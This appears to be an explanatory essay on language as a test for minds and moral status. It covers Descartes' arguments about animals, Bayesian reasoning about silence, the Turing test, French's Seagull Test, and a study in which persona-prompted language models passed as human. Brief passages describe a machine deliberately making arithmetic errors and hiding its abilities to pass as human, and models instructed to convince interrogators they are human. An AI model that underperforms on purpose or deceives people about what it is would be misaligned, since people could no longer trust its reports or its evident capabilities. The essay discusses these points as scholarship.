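# The language test for minds and the beings it leaves out

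## What is the language criterion, and what can silence show?

The language criterion is any rule that treats the use of language, or of communication like it, as the test of whether a being has a mind or matters morally. René Descartes applied such a rule to animals in the seventeenth century, arguing that they lack thought because they lack speech. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their conversation. The idea is appealing because people learn what others think mostly by talking to them. A being that gives sensible answers on whatever topic comes up seems to have a mind, but a being that gives no answers is harder to judge.

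ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, held typed conversations, largely by turning the user's sentences back into questions. Judged by language alone, it ranks above a chicken, which has no words. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, compared the two on much wider evidence. They polled experts on 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself internally and how well it solves abstract visual puzzles, and worked out what the answers imply under 13 perspectives on consciousness. The evidence strongly favored consciousness in chickens and weighed heavily against it in ELIZA. It also weighed against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, which talk far better than ELIZA, though much less heavily. Few people would still rank ELIZA above the chicken, but Shiller and colleagues urge caution about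 the exact probabilities, which rest on small expert surveys.

### Moral patients, moral status and sentience

A moral patient is a being whose interests count for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. The Cambridge University Press chapter *Moral Status* explains the idea with a painting. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the painting. People disagree about whether dogs are moral patients. A dog is one if kicking it is wrong because of what the kick does to the dog, and not only because it upsets the owner.

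A moral patient has moral status, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines as mattering morally, to some degree, for one's own sake. Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees, with ordinary human adults at the top. A being can have it without understanding morality. An adult can wrong an infant, for example, even though the infant cannot recognize a moral claim. The encyclopedia's *The Moral Status of Animals* makes the general point that the beings that can recognize moral claims are not the same class as the beings that can be wronged.

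Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is narrower than consciousness. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, uses David Chalmers's example of a "Vulcan", a being that has experiences but never finds them pleasant or unpleasant. McClelland assumes, as many philosophers do, that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. *Moral Status* defends the same view because things can go better or worse for a being, from its own point of view, only if it can feel. Some philosophers base moral status on something other than sentience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a being with no feelings could be a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good.

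None of these definitions includes language, so anyone who wants to use it as a test has to explain how it is connected to minds or moral status. There are at least four ways to do that.

### Four versions of the criterion

The strongest version of the language criterion holds that a mind requires language. On this view, a being without a language has no unexpressed thoughts, because thinking requires the kind of structure that only a language provides. Philosophers call this view lingualism, and its defenders usually apply it to beliefs and desires rather than to feelings. A being only has to have a language, not use it, so a monk under a vow of silence still meets the criterion.

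A more cautious version treats language as the only sure evidence of a mind, which leaves room for minds that go undetected. In his *Correspondence*, Descartes told the English philosopher Henry More in February 1649 that speech is "the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body". In the same letter he granted that nobody can prove that animals have no thought, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts, but he thought it probable that they had none.

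Another version of the criterion concerns morality rather than minds. On this view, language gives a being moral standing. A silent animal might think and feel a good deal and still have no claim on anybody, because having a claim depends on being able to make one, or on taking part in the exchange of reasons through which people hold one another to account. Discoveries about animal minds cannot refute this view directly. Infants are a more serious problem for it, since they make no claims in words and almost everyone believes they have claims on others.

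The last version of the criterion concerns procedure: in practice, claims reach the people who decide on them through language. Voters, plaintiffs and petitioners all use words, so a being without words depends on somebody else to bring its case. For example, a government can accept that hens suffer and still hear only from farmers.

In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the legal scholar Christopher Stone (1972) rejected the argument that streams and forests cannot go to court because they cannot speak. Corporations, infants, states and universities cannot speak either, and lawyers speak for them. He proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects, as they do for people who can no longer manage their own affairs.

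Stone also worked out what happens when a stream has no guardian. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the downstream landowners who sue can prove only $3,000 in losses of their own. If cleaning up would cost the factory more than $3,000, it may prefer to pay the landowners and go on polluting, and none of the money goes to repair the stream. The landowners may not even sue, because they may be polluters themselves or depend on the factory for their living. Although Stone did not argue that streams have feelings, the same arithmetic applies to a sentient being if a court counts its injuries only as losses to someone else.

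### Signs, conditions and definitions

A constitutive claim is about what something is, and an evidential claim is about how to tell that it is there. For example, a fever is a raised body temperature, and a flushed face is only a sign of one, so a pale patient may have a fever but a patient with a normal temperature does not. Lingualism is a constitutive claim about minds, and the view that language confers standing is one about moral status. Descartes' remark to More is evidential. The practical gate is neither, since it describes how institutions work.

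The other distinction is between sufficient and necessary conditions. A sufficient condition guarantees that something is so, while a necessary condition must hold for it to be so. *Moral Status* uses "person" to mean a being with some sense of its own life story. On its account, being a person is sufficient for moral status but not necessary, because a bird has no such sense and someone who beats a bird to death still wrongs it.

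Failing a condition for something rules it out only if the condition is necessary. McClelland gives the example of sharks, which lack the cone cells for telling colors apart. An animal must represent color visually to experience it, so sharks have no color experience, and we can conclude this without knowing whether they are conscious at all. Silence could rule out a mind in the same way only if language were necessary for having one. The claim that everything that speaks has a mind does not establish this, because it allows that some things that don't speak have minds too.

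Mary Anne Warren, an American philosopher writing about abortion, tried out the distinction on aliens. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, imagined a space traveler who meets utterly unfamiliar beings and has to decide whether they are persons with full moral rights or something he may eat. She listed five traits as central to personhood:

- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
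- reasoning
- self-motivated activity
- the capacity to communicate messages on indefinitely many topics
- self-awareness

Communication is one of Warren's five criteria for personhood, but she did not insist on it. She thought consciousness and reasoning might be sufficient by themselves, and she considered these two, and perhaps self-motivated activity, the best candidates for necessary conditions. She was firm only that a being that meets none of the five criteria is not a person.

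Her traveler might also look for art, religion or tools. Warren wrote that finding them would be good evidence of persons, but that their absence would not be adequate evidence that there were none, because a people could have outgrown such things or never developed them. The same reasoning can be extended to speech. Being a person in Warren's sense takes more than being a moral patient, so a being that met none of her criteria for personhood except the capacity to feel pain could still be one that the traveler ought not to hurt.

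### How much silence counts

Silence can still be evidence. In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Stephens (2011) showed that the common saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under ordinary conditions. When someone looks for a thing that is more likely to turn up if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, failing to find it makes the hypothesis less probable. For example, snow without bear tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by. It stops being evidence if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying in the cabin, because the snow would then look the same either way. It is also no evidence for someone who never looked outside.

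Stephens' argument establishes the direction of the change and leaves its size open. For silence, a short calculation gives the size. Let P(M) be the probability, before listening, that a being has a mind. Let h be the chance that a minded being of this kind would speak to us legibly, that is, in a way we could notice and recognize as speech. Assume for the moment that only beings with minds speak. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

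P(M given silence) = P(M)(1 − h) / [P(M)(1 − h) + 1 − P(M)]

The numerator is the probability that the being has a mind and is silent. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that it has no mind, since a being without a mind is certain to be silent.

Suppose there are 1,000 beings and half of them have minds, so that P(M) = 0.5. If h = 0.99, then 495 of the 500 beings with minds speak and 5 do not. Those 5 are among 505 silent beings, so the probability that a silent being has a mind is about 1%. If h = 0.1, only 50 of the beings with minds speak. The other 450 are among 950 silent beings, so the probability is about 47%, only slightly below the original 50%.

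These numbers and those in the table below are invented. The table gives the probability that a silent being has a mind, for other starting probabilities.

| Chance h that a minded being would speak | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Silence multiplies the odds of a mind (the chance for, divided by the chance against) by 1 − h, whatever the starting odds. It is strong evidence against a mind only where there was good reason to expect speech. At h = 1 it is conclusive, which is the result lingualism would give for a being known to have no language. At h = 0 it carries no information, as with a three-week-old infant, since no infant talks at that age.

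The assumption that only minded beings speak was reasonable in Descartes' day but is much less so now that machines talk. Suppose h is still 0.99, but nine in ten of the mindless beings speak as well. Of the same 1,000 beings, 495 with minds and 450 without would talk, so hearing one talk would raise the probability that it has a mind only from 50% to 52%. Silence would also be weaker evidence against a mind, leaving a probability of 9% instead of 1%.

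What a machine says about itself may not help much either. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a language model's statements about itself are excellent evidence of where they came from, which is different from evidence that they are true. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) put more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience to models from three families. The models consistently denied being sentient, while attributing consciousness to humans. Kaiser and Enderby then used classifiers trained on the models' internal activity to check whether the denials were untruthful, and found no clear evidence that they were. Anyone who treats fluent speech as sufficient for sentience would have to count these models as sentient, contrary to what the models say about themselves.

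For silent beings, the hard part is estimating h. Before a minded being can speak to us legibly, its kind must have something like a language, it must use that language toward us, and we must be able to pick it up and recognize it. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, h is only one in eight. The estimate also depends on what "mind" means. A being's silence might be fair evidence that it does no abstract reasoning but almost no evidence about whether it can be in pain. Descartes told More that he was speaking of thought, not of life or sensation. He believed that a thinking being would be likely to speak, because animals easily show anger, fear and hunger through sounds and movements, but nobody had ever observed one using such means to express anything else.

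## How did Descartes argue from the absence of speech to the absence of mind?

Descartes first published this argument in Part V of *A Discourse on Method* (1637), twelve years before he wrote to More. It was part of a larger project in physiology to explain heartbeat, digestion, sleep and movement by the arrangement and motion of bodily parts, much as one explains a clock by its wheels and weights. On this account, an animal is a machine that God built, far better made than any human machine but working on the same principles. Historians call this the doctrine of the animal-machine, or *bête-machine*. The human body is a machine too, but Descartes held that God joins a soul to it, a thinking thing that could never have arisen from matter. Since nobody can see a soul, he needed an outward way to tell which bodies have one.

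### Two tests for a machine in human form

Descartes wrote that if a machine had the organs and outward shape of an ape, we could not tell it from a real ape. But he argued that we could always tell a machine in human shape from a real person, because it would fail two tests.

The first test is conversation. Descartes granted that a machine could utter words, even in response to what happened to it. It might ask what someone wanted when touched in one place, and cry out that it was being hurt when touched in another. But he thought it could not arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human being can. Turing's test of 1950 relies on much the same idea.

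The words of the machine's cry make sense and fit the occasion. The machine fails because a single cause sets off the cry, as pressing a button rings a doorbell. If someone asked it whether the pain was worse than yesterday's, it would have no part for replying. The builder would have to add another connection for each new remark, and there is no end to the remarks that people can make.

The second test is action. A machine might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others, and its failures would show that it was not acting from knowledge. Descartes called reason a "universal instrument" because it is useful on every occasion, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", or impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to have enough different organs to cope with everything that happens in life.

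Animals do outdo people at some tasks. Descartes called their skill *industrie*, which the translator's notes in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gloss as something like practical intelligence. He argued that if this skill came from reason, the animals would have more reason than we do and would surpass us in everything. Since the same animals show no skill at all in other tasks, he concluded that they have no reason and that nature acts in them through their organs, just as a clock, which has no reason, measures time better than a person can.

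This conclusion is too strong. Uneven performance may show that an animal has no universal instrument, but the animal could still understand a few things, just as someone who is brilliant at navigation and hopeless with money still understands navigation.

A silent being could in principle pass the second test by solving many kinds of new problems. But in his later letters, Descartes relied on signs alone. He told the Marquess of Newcastle that signs were the only outward behavior that could show that people's bodies contain a thinking soul.

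### Parrots, deaf people and people with severe impairments

Descartes applied both tests to animals. For the speech test, he first had to rule out the possibility that animals think but lack the organs to express their thoughts. He pointed out that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but never show that they understand them. People born deaf cannot speak as others do, but they invent signs to tell their thoughts to companions who have time to learn them. Descartes counted such signing as speech from the start. Vocal organs are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for language.

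He also claimed that all human beings, even "idiots", can put words together to make their thoughts understood. He used this claim to argue that animals have no reason at all, not merely less than we have. Speaking must take very little reason, he thought, since even the dullest people manage it. Individuals also vary within every species, so if apes had souls like ours but weaker, the best ape should speak at least as well as the least capable child. No ape does, so Descartes concluded that the souls of animals must be of a wholly different nature.

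The claim about human beings is false. Some people with profound intellectual disabilities never acquire words or signs, and others lose them through brain injury or dementia. Descartes could have answered this as he answered More in April 1649. More had objected that Descartes's reasons for denying thought to animals apply equally to infants. Descartes replied that he would not judge infants to have minds if he did not see that they have the same nature as adults, whereas animals never develop to a point where they show any certain sign of thought.

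This reply protects infants, but it changes the test. An infant now passes because other members of its species speak. If a species has no speakers, every member fails, whatever the individual is like.

Some ancient writers had suggested that animals have languages that we do not understand. Descartes answered that if they did, they could make their thoughts known to us as easily as to one another, since they have many organs like ours. That is hard to reconcile with his remark that deaf people use signs that only companions with time to learn them can understand. He did not mention anyone who had made a similar effort to learn how magpies communicate.

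### The letters to Newcastle and More

On 23 November 1646 Descartes wrote to Newcastle to reject the view of the essayist Michel de Montaigne, who had attributed understanding to animals. In the letter he set out three conditions that an utterance must meet to count as evidence of thought:

- It must consist of words or other signs, so the signing of deaf people counts.
- It must be relevant to the topic at hand. This excludes parrots but includes mad people, who can talk to the point without following reason.
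- It must not express a passion, meaning a state such as fear, hope, joy or the wish to eat. This excludes cries of joy or sadness and anything that people can train an animal to do.

The argument depends mostly on the third condition. Descartes wrote that if a magpie has learned to say "hullo" to its mistress because she gives it a titbit, the word only expresses the bird's wish to eat. He added that the tricks of dogs, horses and monkeys likewise express their fear, hope or joy. Cottingham (1978), in *A Brute to the Brutes?*, borrows a term from the linguist Noam Chomsky to explain that animal sounds are never "stimulus-free", because some natural impulse always prompts them.

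Descartes excluded the passions because he believed that they can move a body without any thought. In people, thought accompanies these movements, but he reasoned that they cannot depend on thought because they often happen against our will. He gave other examples of action without thought, such as walking or eating without paying attention. We also put out our hands when we fall, even if we have resolved not to. Sleepwalkers were said to swim across rivers that would have drowned them awake.

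Descartes then considered the objection that, since the organs of animals are not very different from ours, some thought may go with them, though of a much less perfect kind. He replied that if animals thought as we do, they would have immortal souls as we do. He found this unlikely because, he argued, if some animals had such souls, all of them would, and he could not believe it of creatures as imperfect as oysters and sponges.

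The reply overlooks the objection's premise, which is that some animals have organs resembling ours. Dogs have such organs and sponges, which have no nerves at all, do not, so there is a reason to attribute thought to some animals and not to others. The reply also assumes that whatever thinks has an immortal soul, so it has no force for anyone who doubts this.

Descartes had a religious motive for distinguishing human souls from animal souls. In the *Discourse* he wrote that no error except the denial of God does more to lead weak minds away from virtue than the belief that animals have souls like ours. People who believed it would conclude that they had no more to hope for or fear after death than flies and ants.

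He was more cautious in his letter to More of 5 February 1649. Since he thought that neither side could prove its case, he asked which was more probable. He found one argument in favor of animal thought. Animals have eyes, ears and tongues like ours, so they probably have sensations like ours, and our sensations include thought. Against it he set several arguments:

- It is more probable that worms, flies and caterpillars move like machines than that they all have immortal souls.
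- Convulsions show that a body can move vigorously and in varied ways despite the mind.
- People can build automata that move without thought, so nature can presumably build much better ones.
- No animal has ever used real speech. This was the argument he considered the most important.

Descartes limited his conclusion to thought. He granted that animals are alive, though he took life to be simply the heat of the heart, and that they have sensation, in so far as it depends on a part of the body. He said that his opinion was less hard on animals than kind to people, because it cleared people of "even a suspicion of crime" when they eat or kill animals.

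Descartes granted that animals have sensation, but his acquittal of people who eat or kill them follows only if "sensation" means very little. If it includes pain that the animal feels, then showing that the animal cannot think does not excuse someone who hurts it. If it means only a motion in the nerves, the acquittal is easier to defend, but Descartes has not conceded that animals feel anything. He also said nothing about causing animals pain.

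### The step from no speech to no thought

The argument from speech in the *Discourse* and the two letters can be put in five steps:

1. Animals do not lack the means to give signs, since magpies can pronounce words and deaf people manage without speech.
2. Animals readily use sounds and movements to express their passions to us.
3. If a kind of being had thoughts and could give signs, some of its members would use signs to express thoughts that are not passions.
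4. Nobody has ever observed an animal doing this.
5. Therefore animals have no thoughts.

The argument moves from "no speech" to "no thought" at step 3. Someone could accept all the observations about magpies and dogs and still reject that step. Descartes supported it in the letter to Newcastle by saying that dogs express their passions to us and "would express their thoughts also if they had any". But a dog might have thoughts that it cannot put into signs or does not wish to share. A cry for hunger does not give an animal a sign for "the river was higher last week", even if it remembers the river.

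Step 3 is the claim that h in the earlier calculation, the chance that a being with a mind would speak to us in a way we could understand, is close to 1. All of Descartes' evidence for this comes from human beings. It shows that human thinkers nearly always find a way to use language, even when they cannot hear, but not what other thinkers would do. Watching more magpies would not help much, because if magpies as a kind have no language, they will all fail to speak for the same reason.

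Descartes did not infer a lack of mind from a lack of speech in beings he could not have expected to hear from. In a June 1647 letter about the size of the universe, he wrote that he knew of no argument against the existence of intelligent creatures "in the stars or elsewhere", and he left the question undecided.

In *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, Newman (2001) reconstructs the argument so that it depends less on speech. On this reading, Descartes first argues that mechanical causes can explain all animal behavior that doesn't look reasoned. He then uses the two tests to argue that mechanical causes are also the best explanation of the behavior that does. He concludes that, since we should not believe in things that explain nothing, we should not believe in animal souls or in any animal consciousness.

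Newman also argues that failing the tests shows that behavior does not come from reason, but passing them does not show that it does, because a machine might imitate the effects of reasoning. If Newman is right, the common charge that Descartes badly underestimated machines is wrong. But this reading is difficult to reconcile with the *Discourse*, where Descartes says that machines could never use words as we do, and with his statement to More that speech is a certain sign of thought.

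If Newman is right about the structure of the argument, its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A rule against unnecessary explanations gives us a reason not to assume that animals have minds, but it is not evidence that they have none. An animal could have feelings even if we do not need those feelings to explain how its legs move.

### What happens to cries of pain

Descartes' rule against counting expressions of passion makes sense in a test for reasoning. A man who shouts when he hits his thumb has not shown that he can reason. But in a test for suffering, the rule excludes the most relevant evidence. Yelping, whimpering and struggling to get away all express passions, so none of them count, even though an animal in pain may have nothing to express except its pain.

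A being that feels pain but has no thoughts beyond its feelings will never produce the kind of sign Descartes asks for. We therefore can't tell from the lack of such a sign whether the being suffers, which Jeremy Bentham later argued is the question that matters.

A correspondent named Pollot raised a similar objection in February 1638. He wrote that animals have a sort of language in which they express their anger, fear, love and sorrow, and that no clock has such passions. Descartes answered with a thought experiment about a man who has never seen any animals except human beings. The man has built automata in the shape of people, horses, dogs and birds, which cry when someone strikes them and run away from loud noises. He has sometimes mistaken one for a person, and he has learned that only the two tests reliably tell automata from people. One day he sees real animals and notices that they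 fail both tests. Descartes thought the man would conclude that they were automata too, only better made, and that they had no real feeling or emotion.

The man's experience may not support this conclusion. Unless he has never met a baby, he already knows of beings that feel pain and cry when hurt but cannot answer questions. If he looked inside a dog, he would also find that it resembles him far more than it resembles his machines. Descartes knew of this resemblance. He based the diagram of the brain in his *Optics* on a sheep's brain, and he told his friend Marin Mersenne, a French friar, that what he had to say applied to both animals and people.

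Descartes replied to Pollot that outward resemblance does not prove inward resemblance. He was right, but an outward difference, such as the lack of speech, does not prove an inward difference either.

### Did Descartes deny that animals feel?

According to the traditional reading, Descartes believed that animals have no feeling or awareness of any kind, so that a whimpering dog with a broken paw is not really in pain. Cottingham argues that this reading runs together seven different claims:

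1. An animal's body is a machine.
2. It is an automaton.
3. Animals have no thoughts.
4. They have no language.
5. They are not conscious of themselves.
6. They are not conscious of anything.
7. They feel nothing at all.

Cottingham accepts that Descartes held the first five, thinks he was unclear about the sixth, and finds some evidence that he believed the seventh to be false. Calling an animal a machine did not rule out feeling, because Descartes called the human body a machine in the same sense. In the seventeenth century "automaton" probably meant only something that moves itself. Cottingham also argues that Descartes used "thought" to mean the mind's reflective awareness of its own states, which an animal could lack while still feeling pain.

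Cottingham also points out that Descartes wrote to Newcastle of the fear, hope and joy of animals, and told More that he did not deny them sensation. Cottingham finds it inconceivable that Descartes would have proudly presented his correspondents with an argument as weak as "it does not speak, therefore it does not feel".

The main difficulty for this interpretation, as Cottingham acknowledges, is Descartes' dualism. Descartes divided everything in the created world into thinking things and extended things, which take up space. An animal is not a thinking thing, so it must be wholly extended, and its hunger can only be motions in its body. Cottingham thinks Descartes never properly separated consciousness from self-consciousness, and so spoke of animal joy and fear without noticing that his theory did not allow for them.

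Other letters support the traditional reading. In October 1637 Descartes told a critic named Fromondus that animals see without being aware of seeing, as we do when our mind is elsewhere. In that state, images form on the retina and our limbs may move without our knowing it. In June 1640 he told Mersenne that pain exists only in the understanding, and that animals have only the bodily movements that accompany pain in us, "not pain in the strict sense".

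A defender of Cottingham could say that pain "in the strict sense" means reflective awareness of pain. That would explain the letter to Mersenne, but not so easily the reply to Pollot, in which the man concludes that animals have no real feeling. When Descartes wrote of a dog's fear, he may have meant only its movements. The texts as a whole suggest that he denied that animals feel pain, although his wording to More was milder.

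On either interpretation, the absence of speech does not by itself show the absence of feeling. If Cottingham is right, Descartes never drew that conclusion. On the traditional reading, he needed two steps to reach it. He first took animals' lack of speech as evidence that they have no thought, then claimed that pain, by its nature, can exist only in a being with an understanding. Someone could accept the first step and reject the second.

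### Early objections and Cartesian replies

In *Four Letters of Henry More to René Descartes*, More praised almost everything in Descartes' philosophy but called this doctrine the most abhorrent to him. In December 1648, he complained that Descartes had condemned animals because they could not "plead their cause before their judge". More thought their behavior was evidence in their favor. He argued that a parrot could not imitate a voice unless it heard it, and that a parrot that asks for food seems to know what it wants. He added that a hungry dog that has stolen something creeps away with its nose to the ground, as if it knew what it had done.

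Descartes replied that he could easily explain the cunning of dogs and foxes by the structure of their bodies. He added in his second letter that a wagging tail is only a movement that accompanies a passion, and is different from speech. He and More largely agreed about what animals do, and both accepted that a bird may say a word because it wants food. More took this desire as a sign of an inner life, while Descartes thought that bodily mechanisms could account for it.

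More also suspected that the real issue was immortality. He asked why Descartes, if he had to choose between making animals into machines and giving them immortal souls, did not choose the souls, as Pythagoras and Plato had. Descartes replied with his argument about worms, flies and caterpillars, which depends on how absurd it seems for such animals to have immortal souls, not on whether they can speak.

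Newman reports that the French philosopher Pierre Gassendi accused Descartes of a double standard for explaining animal behavior by "blind impulse" but similar human behavior quite differently. Newman answers that Descartes explained some human behavior mechanically too. Descartes held that only reasoned behavior required a soul, and that the heart beats, the stomach digests and the hands fly up to protect the head without the soul's direction.

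This answers the charge of inconsistency but creates a problem about feeling. When a man runs from a wolf, Descartes can say that the machinery of the man's body would be enough to make him run. Yet the man also feels afraid. A complete mechanical explanation of his running does not show that he feels no fear, so the same kind of explanation cannot show that a sheep feels none.

The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie took the opposite approach to More's. In *Man a Machine* (1747) he agreed that animals are machines but argued that people are too, and that their thoughts arise from the organization of their bodies. If he was right, a dog could think or feel without an immortal soul, and the question of whether oysters have souls would not arise. He also suggested that a teacher might teach an ape to speak with the methods that had worked with deaf pupils.

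Descartes had died in 1650, but the *Discourse* contains material for two replies. The first is that deaf people invent signs without a teacher, while apes, which have hands, do not. The second is that no machine could have enough different parts to do everything that reason can do, including answering whatever people say to it. The first reply again takes human beings as the model for all thinkers. The second has turned out to be wrong, because machines can now converse on almost any topic.

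## Does the Turing test exclude minds that cannot converse?

The Turing test began as a party game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Most later readers have simplified this "imitation game" to whether an interrogator can tell a machine from a person by typed conversation alone.

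Turing offered the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he found too unclear to answer. Typing hides the players' voices and bodies, so a machine does not lose merely because it looks like one, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one of his sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. A machine may therefore have to hide an ability to pass as human.

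### What Turing said about failing

Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man who pretended to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. Likewise, a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that if someone nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game well, we need not worry about the objection.

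This reply applies only to machines that pass the test, so it gives no reason to think that a machine that fails has no thoughts. Turing treated passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

Turing's remarks on animals fit this reading. When he discussed the view that God gives souls only to human beings, he replied that God could surely give one to an elephant, which could not play the imitation game. He also said that he saw a greater difference between typical living things and lifeless ones than between people and other animals. He was answering theologians in their own terms, not offering a theory of animal minds, but someone who thought that only beings that can converse have minds is unlikely to have written this.

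Turing also called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". This is hard to reconcile with his concession that a machine might think in a way the game does not detect, which is possible only if "thinking" means something more than doing well in the game. Many readers have focused on the dismissive remark and called Turing a behaviorist, someone who defines mental states in terms of behavior. If they were right, there would be no further question about whether a being that fails the game can think.

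### Turing's debt to Descartes

*Descartes' influence on Turing* (Abramson, 2011) argues that Turing was not a behaviorist and that he probably had Descartes' language test in mind. The evidence is Turing's copy of a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, held in an archive at King's College, Cambridge. Turing used a heavy pencil line to mark the passage he quoted in his own paper. Abramson found a second line, drawn so hard that it dented the next five pages. It is beside Jefferson's summary of Descartes' two tests, including the claim that no machine could respond to the sense of everything people say in its presence.

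The pencil mark makes it very likely that Turing knew of the language test when he wrote his paper. It cannot show that he got his idea from Descartes, and Abramson allows that Descartes may only have helped Turing make an existing idea more definite.

According to Abramson, both tests also treat conversation as nearly certain evidence of something hidden that a mind must have. For Descartes this was an immaterial soul, and for Turing, Abramson argues, it was a kind of unpredictability. On this reading, a machine thinks only if even someone who can read its program cannot foresee what it will do. Turing said in 1951 that it would be a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built up a structure planned in advance. If Abramson is right, Turing did believe in a necessary condition for thinking, but the condition was unpredictability rather than conversation,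 and a silent being could meet it.

González (2019), in *Classical AI linguistic understanding and the insoluble Cartesian problem*, is more critical of Turing for keeping Descartes' assumption that understanding language reveals a mind, while rejecting his claim that machines cannot think. González argues that real understanding also requires first-person awareness of what the words mean, and that no set of computational steps amounts to that awareness.

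Turing did not infer, as Descartes did, that beings without speech do not think, and one of Turing's arguments can be used against that inference. He was answering critics who had seen many machines, all of them limited, and concluded that every machine must be limited in the same ways. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Descartes generalized in a similar way when he took human beings, the only thinkers he knew of, as a guide to how all thinkers would behave.

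### The Seagull Test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French used a parable about flight to explain the problem with failing the Turing test. The inhabitants of a Nordic island know of only one flying animal, the seagull. Two philosophers there try to define flying. One suggests that it means moving through the air, and the other throws a pebble into the sea as a counterexample. Staying aloft also fails as a definition because clouds, smoke and balloons stay aloft, and having wings and feathers fails because penguins have both.

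The philosophers give up on defining flight and devise a test. They track a real seagull on one radar screen and the supposed flying machine on another. They may run any experiment they like but can watch only the screens. If they can never tell which is the seagull, they certify that the machine flies. If they can tell, they withhold judgment, because they agree that "failing the Test proves nothing".

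French imagined philosophers on an island who test for flight by checking whether something flies like a Nordic seagull. Bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs correctly fail, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds. French suspected that only seagulls would pass, and perhaps only seagulls from that island, so the philosophers can't use the test to learn about other kinds of flight. He concluded that the Turing test is likewise a test for human intelligence, not for intelligence in general, though he accepted that anything that passed it would be intelligent.

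French also objected that the test does not measure degrees of intelligence. He thought spiders have a little intelligence, sparrows more, dogs and monkeys still more, and eight-year-old children even more. All these animals would fail the test, so it would not distinguish a monkey from a spider.

French devised questions that draw on unconscious associations to show how closely a machine would have to resemble us. People recognize "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". They also have opinions about invented words, such as that "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal but "Flugly" would suit a child's teddy bear. An interrogator could put such questions to a sample of people beforehand and then see which player's answers were closer to theirs. French thought that a machine could match them only if it had experienced the world as we have. In *Peeking behind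 the screen* (2000), he called the test too "anthropocentric" to measure machine intelligence in general, because only a machine that duplicated our bodies, behavior and social lives could pass it.

He was wrong on this point, or at least far too pessimistic. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, now imitate people well enough to win the game. Their success does not affect the parable's point about failure, because a machine that flew exactly like a seagull would not be evidence that bats cannot fly.

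### How a sufficient test becomes a gate

Suppose the island's council builds a landing strip and opens it only to things that can fly. It asks the philosophers for a list, and they name everything that has passed the Seagull Test. When a helicopter arrives, the council turns it away, although the philosophers never said that helicopters cannot fly. Their test has two verdicts, "flies" and "no judgment", but the council can only admit or refuse. With no other test to consult, it refuses anything that receives "no judgment".

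A test of minds can exclude beings without giving a wrong answer. Suppose 500 beings have minds and 50 of them can hold a conversation. A conversational test certifies those 50 and leaves the status of the other 450 undecided. If a law protects only certified beings, it excludes those 450. They are false negatives of the law, although the test didn't classify any of them as mindless.

The philosophers wanted to be certain about whatever passed, so they included features in their test that have nothing to do with flying, such as a seagull's way of dipping in the air. Every extra demand of this kind makes a pass more trustworthy but also excludes more real fliers. The remedy is to add other tests that a flier can pass instead. A rule that also admitted anything able to take off, steer and land under its own power would let in the helicopter and the hummingbird, even though neither resembles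 a seagull on the radar.

### Machines that pass

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with modern systems. They first released the results in 2025 and published them in a journal in May 2026. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid participants recruited online through Prolific. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games. A system passed if interrogators did no better than chance, picking out the human about half the time.

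Some of the language models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, and background information such as recent news. Others also received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experiment included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak imitation.

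Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific in 396 games with 15-minute chats. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5. The table shows how often interrogators judged each system to be the human.

| System | 5-minute chats | 15-minute chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
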